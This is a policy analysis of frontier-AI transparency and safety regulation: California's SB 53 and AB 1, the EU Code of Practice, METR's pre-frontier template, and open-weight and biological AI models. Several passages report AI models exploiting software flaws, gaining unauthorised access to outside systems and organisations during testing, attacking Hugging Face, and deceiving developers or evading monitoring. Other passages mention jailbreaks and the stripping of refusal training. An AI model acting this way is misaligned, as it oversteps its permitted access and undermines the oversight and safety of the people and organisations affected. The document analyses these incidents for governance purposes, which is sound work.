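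The drift will probably continue. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic once estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Kaplan also showed that later training can add a lot of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. SB 53 sensibly counts the computation used in those later stages, but does not adjust for gains in efficiency.

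In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

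Kaplan prefers to combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new models. These tests would be awkward as the only trigger for SB 53, because a company would have to run them to find out whether it must report the results. A simpler change would be to keep using the compute threshold to decide which companies are covered, but require them to report on every significant new model. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked much this way, and it clearly covered models at the intermediate level.

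### The case for disclosure first

SB 53 rests on the idea that a government should gather evidence before it fixes detailed rules. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long report led by Scott Singer on how to implement the law. The report describes a dilemma in which a rule made too early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

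The history of safety testing supports this approach. If California had written the best biological tests of 2023 into law, developers might now have to run quick quizzes that nearly every leading model passes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have similar laws, which also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This makes it easier for a company to prepare one set of documents for all three states, but a weakness in the shared design could affect all of them.

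Critics can fairly object that a large developer has to obey only rules that it wrote and can rewrite. After a material change to its framework, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval. The law may even discourage precise promises, since a promise to run a specific test is easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Still, the attorney general can enforce these promises, which makes them stronger than the voluntary pledges that companies made at the White House and in Seoul.

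Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, including safety, accountability and data handling, finds only partial or vague alignment, and concludes that the law is "foundational but limited". Some of the shortfall is unsurprising, because lawmakers deliberately limited the law to catastrophic risk. But the analysis also questions whether disclosure can adequately address that risk, which is a fair criticism even given the law's narrow purpose.

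### The first year

Plenty of evidence about AI risks emerged in SB 53's first year, but the law doesn't seem to have produced much of it. The Carnegie report notes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. California learned about some of the most serious cases because companies chose to disclose them.

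The definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why. Developers must report these incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without any reported injuries, so even this unusually serious event may not have qualified.

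The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, and until then the public can't tell how many reports the office has received. The public also has little evidence of enforcement. The Midas Project's complaints have led to no known penalty, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI did not rely on SB 53.

Ziosi and her co-writers still regard the law as a critical first step. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify decisions that will shape the law for years, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which administers parts of the law, and another now works for Anthropic. These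 connections give the writers practical knowledge, though they also matter when weighing the report's conclusions.

### From publication to checking

The reliability of a transparency report depends on the company that writes it, and in 2026 California began to consider outside checks. One proposal, SB 813, would create an AI standards and safety commission. The Senate passed an early version by 31 votes to 7. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) opened its analysis by quoting an argument that audits let people make informed choices about AI. *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (MLex, 2026) reports that the legislature approved the bill at the end of August and describes it as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

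Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then introduced a much stronger proposal, AB 1, on December 7. It would rename SB 53 the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act and rewrite large parts of it. According to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), it would cover more companies and extend to the development of models. The table compares the current law with the bill as introduced, using Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and, for the compute line, Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

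| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recent loss-of-control incidents | Unclear whether developers had to report them | Covered |
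| Outside checking | Large developers describe their own approach | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue emergency orders |

The bill addresses several weaknesses in SB 53. Its spending threshold would cover a heavily funded company with few customers. Its lower compute threshold would cover many models at the intermediate level, although it may still miss some, since Anthropic described many of its models as using considerably less than 10^26 operations. Developers would also have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it.

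AB 1 is not yet law. The new legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and lawmakers could change the bill considerably. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, co-sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research.

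Some companies are taking similar steps voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This could be very useful, but Anthropic would choose the evaluators and could end the arrangement. Under AB 1, the state would assign them, which matters most when they find something the company would rather not publish.

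Such checks can vary enormously in quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 goes further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

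Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, and conclude that publication alone can't justify trust. An auditor can read the confidential material and report whether it supports the company's claims. To prevent companies from choosing a lenient auditor, the paper calls for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a major update to the model. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. Their argument is still convincing, because the gaps in Anthropic's reports became known only when METR read the private versions.

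The paper also differs from California in counting a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, however much computation it used. This definition would include the efficient Claude models that SB 53 probably misses. It would also exempt older models from the highest scrutiny as the frontier advances. That is reasonable if the concern is new and poorly understood abilities, but less so if the concern is whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because older models keep that ability.

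## The EU Code of Practice: reports to a regulator and lighter duties for similar models

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models write a much longer report than SB 53 requires, but they send it to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The legal duties come from the EU's AI Act. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet them. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means.

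The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, except some open-source developers, to keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the provider of a model well behind the frontier may only have to keep the documentation.

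### A form for every general-purpose model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a Model Documentation Form for the basic level. Companies that build products on the model, the Commission's AI Office, and national authorities each get different details from the form.

| Information | Companies building on the model | AI Office | National authorities |
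|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | A range | Two significant figures | A range |
| Computation used in training | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |

Developers must give product builders the information meant for them without waiting for a request. They give information to the authorities on request, and the authorities must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and keep the answers confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require it.

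The form has no items on tests for dangerous capabilities, refusal training or misuse detection. A developer without an acceptable use policy can write that none exists. The form is therefore a much weaker safety document than the card Anthropic required for an ASL-2 model. It is better on technical facts, since a regulator can learn from it how much computation went into a model, which SB 53's transparency reports don't have to state.

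Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt if they meet the Act's conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. This reduces paperwork for small projects. But access to a model's weights doesn't show where its training data came from, so users of an exempt model may know less about it in some respects than paying customers know about a closed one.

### What goes into a Model Report

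*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk. The assessment must cover at least CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer decides whether each risk is acceptable, and if one isn't, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then explains the assessment, its decisions and any added safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report.

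| Part of the report | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, capabilities, training method, expected uses, versions, topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt |
| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and an account of how the company made its decision |
| Limits of those reasons | Foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold |
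| Risk assessment | Risk estimates; all relevant test results; how testers ran, scored and elicited each test; human comparisons where they apply; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, and the reason for choosing the evaluators or for using none |
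| Outlook | Plans for developing the model over the next six months, and discoveries that change the wider risk, such as a much cheaper training method |

This would fill most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in public cards. The samples are especially useful because they must be random, which prevents developers from picking flattering ones, and because the AI Office can ask for more.

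Unlike STREAM, the Code also sets standards for the tests themselves. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the attackers they have in mind. They also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

A developer must also update the report when one of the conditions that would make its argument fail occurs. For example, a developer might argue that a model is acceptable because its classifiers block nearly all dangerous biology requests. If someone then publishes a reliable jailbreak, the argument has failed and the developer must reassess the model. New tools, a serious incident or a better method of testing can also require an update. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish updating the report before users get the new version. Developers must also update the reports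 for their most capable models every six months, subject to exceptions in the Code, which OpenAI copied into the framework it wrote partly to meet the Code.

The Code gives refusal training, filters and staged access as examples of "appropriate" measures, but unlike Anthropic's ASL-2 standard, it has no fixed list of safeguards for a given risk level. It does link the report to a decision, because a signatory may not release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. The main weakness is that each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could apply the Code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

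### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk. People could be using a new model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results.

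The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level and omits commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken the safeguards.

Confidential reporting largely solves the problem of information hazards, because a developer can show the regulator which steps of a weapons project its model got right, or which data made it better at biology, without helping an attacker. The regulator can also compare reports from different companies, which is difficult when each publishes its own selection of tests. It could check every signatory's public claims against the private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

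The drawback is that far fewer people look for mistakes. Independent biologists and security researchers can't spot a badly chosen human comparison in a report they never see, and confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can tell them. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the regulator's staff. If the regulator has too few experts, it could fail to read the reports closely, however good they are. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

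### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

A company that releases a cheaper version of an assessed model would gain little by repeating every test. The Code therefore reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk:

1. **Choose a reference model.** It must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report at the AI Office. There must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.
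2. **Know the reference model well.** The Code assumes this for a company's own models. To use another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the parameters.
3. **Look for new routes to harm.** The developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
4. **Compare scores.** On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
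5. **Check everything else.** No known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards should make the new model materially more dangerous.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

The fifth step addresses the flaw in OpenAI's reason for publishing no card for GPT-4.1. Under the Code, a less capable new model does not qualify for lighter duties if its safeguards are materially weaker.

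A model that passes doesn't need independent evaluators before release, and its developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it afterwards. If the model passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report either, but must still write the report, justify the comparison, apply appropriate safeguards, monitor the model and report serious incidents.

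Dropping the outside evaluation is reasonable when the reference model has had a thorough one. The exemption from publishing is harder to defend, since summarizing the full report takes little extra work. The exemption also applies to the kind of model likely to be at the intermediate level. The Code could require the developer to publish at least the name of the reference model and the two sets of scores.

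Older reference models are another weak point, because a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can qualify without a Model Report. For example, xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card on 9 July. If Grok 4 was available in the EU that day, it could meet the date condition. It would still qualify only if xAI had no good reason to think its risks were unacceptable, but that is much less demanding than a full assessment.

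The rule limits gradual drift. A model that received only part of the full assessment does not appear to qualify as a reference for the next one, so a developer can't justify lighter duties for a long chain of models by comparing each with the one before it. This depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "full systemic risk assessment".

### A worked example

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model, Rowan, and delivered its Model Report. Five months later, it wants to release Rowan Small, which costs a twentieth as much to run. The scores below come from lightweight benchmarks with an error of about three points, and higher scores mean greater ability.

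| Risk | Rowan | Rowan Small | Other relevant differences | Similarly safe or safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 48% | 41% | None | Yes |
| Cyber offence | 35% | 36% | None | Yes |
| Loss of control | 30% | 22% | None | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 52% | 47% | Low cost makes personal messages to millions of people affordable | No |

The one-point rise in cyber offence is within the error of the test. Manipulation fails despite the lower score, because the price creates a route to harm that was impractical with Rowan. The company therefore needs outside evaluators for manipulation but not for the other three risks. It should also publish a summary, since it can't claim that the model as a whole is similarly safe. If the company limited how many messages each customer could generate, Rowan Small might pass on all four risks, and then the company wouldn't have to publish anything.

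Four months after the release, researchers find a jailbreak that defeats Rowan's biology safeguards, so Rowan loses its status as a reference. The company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped for Rowan Small. If the jailbreak also works on Rowan Small, the company must act sooner, because it has a separate duty to keep the risks acceptable.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

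A developer without an assessed model of its own needs something else to compare with. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for such companies to adapt, uses published scores from human experts and from leading models of early 2024. The company runs cheap benchmarks during development and before release. It can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk only if three things are true:

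- The model scores below a set limit on every test of general ability, such as mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a set limit on every test related to weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank but suggests setting those for dangerous subjects well below the reference scores. On one test of laboratory procedures, for example, the average expert scored 38.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20%. If a company set its limit at 15%, a model that scored 16% would trigger the fuller measures, even if it scored below every other limit.

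Those measures resemble Anthropic's old policy and have the same triggers for repeating the tests. The company halts development if its security falls behind, and it forecasts when its models will reach the limits so it has time to prepare.

The template has two advantages over the EU rule: the company publishes its benchmark scores with each release, and it can start using the template without access to anyone else's model. But cheap benchmarks show little about safeguards or new routes to harm, which the Code also requires developers to consider. The template is therefore better for flagging possible risks than for making a full case that a model is safe.

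### The trouble with a fixed reference point

A fixed reference prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, but it goes out of date. By September 2025, xAI's cheap Grok 4 Fast had scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on the same test of laboratory procedures. As such abilities spread to cheaper models, limits based on early 2024 send more developers to the fuller tests. This errs on the side of caution, but the template no longer shows which developers need only light testing, and small companies may ignore it.

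METR's template allows a company to raise its limits. If the limits follow the frontier, models "behind the frontier" will eventually include some that can give a novice real help with a weapon. New evidence that models at the old level are harmless would be a better reason to raise a limit. Other companies having passed the limit doesn't show that those models are harmless.

A reference model whose risks were acceptable in 2025 may be more dangerous in 2027 if attackers have learned to combine it with better tools. The Code partly deals with this by requiring monitoring and by removing a model's reference status when its risks no longer seem acceptable. Outdated tests are a less obvious problem. A test that has become too easy can hide progress, as OpenAI's multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures did for o3, so the Code's requirement for up-to-date benchmarks is essential.

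The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding weights against theft does little good when a thief could get a better model for free. But each time someone releases a more capable open-weight model, the exemption widens, even if the release was unwise.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but still has to obey the Act. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see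 EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate suspected failures and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a violation. Models already on the market got another year, according to the timetable in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

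The Commission first used its powers that August, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Two incidents soon became the main test of the Act. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

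*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Whether it does matters for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest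 confirmed role.

The Code gives the Commission some support. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious cyberattacks within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the Commission will need a basis in the Act. If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid oversight of its most dangerous experiments by keeping the model in-house. Developers will need to assess risks before such experiments begin if the Commission is right, though they would still owe a Model Report only when a model goes on the market.

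## Open-weight models and biological design tools: when the card is nearly the only condition

Most of the release conditions described so far work only if the developer keeps control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the trained parameters, run them privately and alter them. Companies and university groups also release many biological design tools with open weights. These tools are AI models that learn from genetic sequences or protein structures to make predictions or suggest new designs.

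### What survives a download

The table covers the kinds of measures on Anthropic's old ASL-2 list, plus any developer's powers to fix and withdraw a model it hosts.

| Condition | Developer hosts the model | People have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Works | Survives, though people with a copy may never see a correction |
| Use policy or licence | The developer can close the accounts of people who break it | Survives on paper, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |
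| Reporting channel | A report can lead to a fix for everyone | Reports still arrive, but a fix reaches only people who download the new version |
| Refusal training | Stops many harmful requests | Comes with the model, but gives little protection against a determined user |
| Misuse detection and account bans | Cover every user | Lost, except where another company hosts the model |
| Checks on customers' fine-tuning | Cover every customer | Lost |
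| Patching | Immediate | Lost for existing copies |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Lost |

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training. For a skilled attacker, the formula for expected harm should therefore assume that safeguards block close to none of the added help, so expected harm depends almost entirely on how much the model can help.

A licence still binds companies that want to stay within the law, and a developer can use it to require anyone who hosts the model to keep certain protections. But someone planning an attack has no more reason to obey a licence than to obey a card's list of out-of-scope uses.

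Hosting companies can also restore some of the lost monitoring. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that offer the new model over the internet, and each could watch for misuse by its own customers. But Meta also adapted the model to run on two high-end desktop Macs, so an attacker who can afford the computers can avoid all seven platforms.

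Only the card, the licence and the developer's decision to release remain. Mistakes in that decision are much more serious than they are for a hosted model. When Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, it could at least close it, but a developer that finds a comparable mistake in an open-weight model can only warn people.

### Meta's "moderate" level

Meta began releasing its Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023. Two years later, in its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) explained when it would hold a model back. The company listed catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and for each one wrote "threat scenarios", which are steps an attacker would have to complete. In one scenario, a small group with little skill learns to carry out complex biological work. Meta rated each model by how much it would help an attacker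 complete these steps.

| Level | Effect on a threat scenario | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift | Release |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out the scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The scenario would not happen without this model, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |

"Moderate" was the lowest level, so it covered both harmless models and models just short of significant uplift. The framework set no minimum safeguards for this level. Protections would "depend on the results of evaluations and the release strategy", and Meta said only that it planned to continue publishing model cards. Under this policy, Meta could release the weights of an intermediate-risk model with little more than a model card.

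Meta acknowledged that nobody had reliable numerical measures of significant uplift, so senior managers made the final judgement with advice from experts. Meta was honest about this problem, which other companies shared. But a company that hosts its model can correct a wrong judgement about uplift, while Meta could not do so after releasing the weights.

The choice of baseline was a bigger weakness. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". As other developers released better models, the comparison group would improve, and a new model would more easily qualify as moderate. The definition of "critical" had a similar flaw. If two models could each make the same attack possible, removing either one would not prevent it, so on a literal reading neither would be critical.

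### What replaced the framework

Meta replaced the policy on April 8, 2026 (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). At the same time, it launched a new model, Muse Spark, but kept the weights closed. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to open later versions.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the three levels and adds loss of control to the list of risks. Meta can deploy a model rated "moderate or lower" without specific safeguards against catastrophe. It can also deploy a "high" model, provided it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Four changes matter for open weights:

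- **Baseline.** The policy covers outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Rival chatbots therefore no longer make an outcome count as old news.
- **Testing.** If Meta might release the weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model.
- **Reporting.** Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. It must promptly update the report if opening a previously closed model materially changes the risk.
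- **Cut-offs.** For cyberattacks, Meta gives some actual numbers.

The main cyber cut-off uses simple hacking challenges. A model stays at "moderate or lower" if its success rate is below 75% in every category when it has ten attempts at each challenge. This is stricter than it sounds, because a model that solves a challenge only 13% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). Counting repeated attempts makes sense for open weights, because someone with a private copy can keep trying and nobody sees the failures. A model that reaches the cut-off is provisionally "high" until Meta has tested it on realistic attacks.

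Meta's biology example is less convincing. A model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests in a biological weapons test, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks on its safeguards. Even for a hosted model, 40% is low, because an attacker can rephrase a request until something works. For an open-weight model, refusal scores are weak evidence of what a skilled user could get. Meta also requires safeguards to withstand realistic attackers, including those who retrain the model. If Meta applies that rule strictly, it could hardly ever release the weights of a "high" model with today's methods.

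Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights. Constantin also noted that the EU's open-source exemption does not extend to frontier models. Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. Meta gave it extra safety training, tested it for the most severe risks under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and reported that it met the thresholds for release.

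Meta published a model card that day but described the full evaluation report only as "available soon". Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a problem, but Google could still have restricted the model if critics had found a serious error. Developers of open-weight models need to publish the full report before they release the weights, because later criticism can influence only the next release.

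Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder model proprietary for security and performance reasons. Keeping the strongest model closed and opening a weaker one is a sensible compromise, as long as the weaker model is safe enough to release permanently.

### OpenAI's test of a hostile user

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. Tests had shown that the larger one, as released, did not reach the company's High level. That result would have been enough for most hosted models, but outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, which may make it more capable. OpenAI therefore tested how capable a hostile user could make the larger model. Its researchers used the company's own advanced methods to train versions of it to perform as well as possible in biology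 and cybersecurity, then repeated the tests.

OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below High in both fields, did better than the retrained versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that even a well-equipped attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to High. The retrained versions were slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in parts of biology, but on most tests at least one of those models came close. OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what people could do with open models.

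This is much better evidence than a refusal score, because it measures the model an attacker would use. OpenAI's engineers are more skilled than most attackers, which makes the test conservative. Its weakness is that the weights will remain available for years while training methods and the tools around models keep improving. That is why STREAM calls for longer forecasts for open-weight models.

A model that helped only experts could fall below OpenAI's High threshold, in the range the company once called medium. If new evidence emerges about a hosted model in that range, OpenAI can add a filter or restrict access, but it can't do either for gpt-oss. There is therefore a good case for setting a lower threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

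### DeepSeek and safeguards that stay behind

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese companies have embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is closing the capability gap with the United States. Policies at Meta and OpenAI therefore cover only some of the models people can download.

The documentation for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved but still left a gap. The first technical report, from January 2025, had no safety evaluations. When the journal *Nature* published a revised version that September, DeepSeek included a long safety report and warned that users could retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections. It rated the model itself as moderately safe, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It rated safety much higher when the model was used with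 DeepSeek's "risk control system", which screens conversations on the company's own service.

The second rating is accurate for people who use DeepSeek's service, but the screening does not come with the weights. A card for an open-weight model should show the score without outside filters at least as prominently as the score with them, and preferably add a score after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did.

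### Biological design tools

Biological design tools can speed up work on vaccines, gene therapies and crops. They also pose a different problem from chatbots, because many of them take a sequence or structure and return another one, or a prediction, with no conversation in which the model could refuse. They have mostly been useful to people who already know some biology and can run the software, but that barrier is falling. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) noted that chatbots were starting to help people operate such tools.

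Epoch AI found that only about 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. On its own this figure exaggerates the danger, since many of these tools add very little to the risk and don't need safeguards. The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a more selective survey published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe in September 2025, is more worrying. It assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

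Documentation was also sparse. In 2024 Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of any biological AI model, although more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had pledged to evaluate their systems before release. California's SB 53 and the EU Code do little to fill this gap because both focus on general-purpose models.

One academic group left a sensitive category of data out of its model's training to make the model safer. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the open model on data of that kind. Pannu and her colleagues concluded that the precaution had done little to reduce the real-world risk. The group had acted responsibly, and an accurate card would have described what it did. But readers could easily have assumed that the missing data would also limit later versions of the model.

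### NTI's managed access framework

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, proposed an alternative to open release. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drew on interviews with developers, funders and other experts. They recommend matching access to the tool's risk and to how much of the tool the user receives. A user who gets the code, training data and weights has complete control of the tool, while one who works through an API, an interface to a tool on someone else's computers, can get results without receiving it.

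| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of many organisms, not yet confirmed by experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs improved carriers for gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
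| 4, high | Learns from dangerous pathogens, with new experiments to confirm its results | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

Hosting a tool lowers the access requirements by one level, because the host can monitor requests, keep safeguards in place and revoke access. It may also let more people use the tool, since a small laboratory without powerful computers or programming skills could gain more from a well-run API than from open weights.

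The developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, checks the users. At level 2, full access requires little more than a working email address and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the developer or platform also confirms the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and looks for publications or other links to science. At level 4, it verifies the project through grant documents or a colleague. NTI adapted these steps from DNA suppliers' customer screening, and even the strictest are less demanding than the checks suppliers run on their riskiest orders.

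Licences also get stricter at higher levels. Users of a level 2 tool may share it only with other legitimate users, and users at levels 3 and 4 may not share it at all. One careless or dishonest user could still leak a copy, so for the riskiest tools, developers could let approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks downloads.

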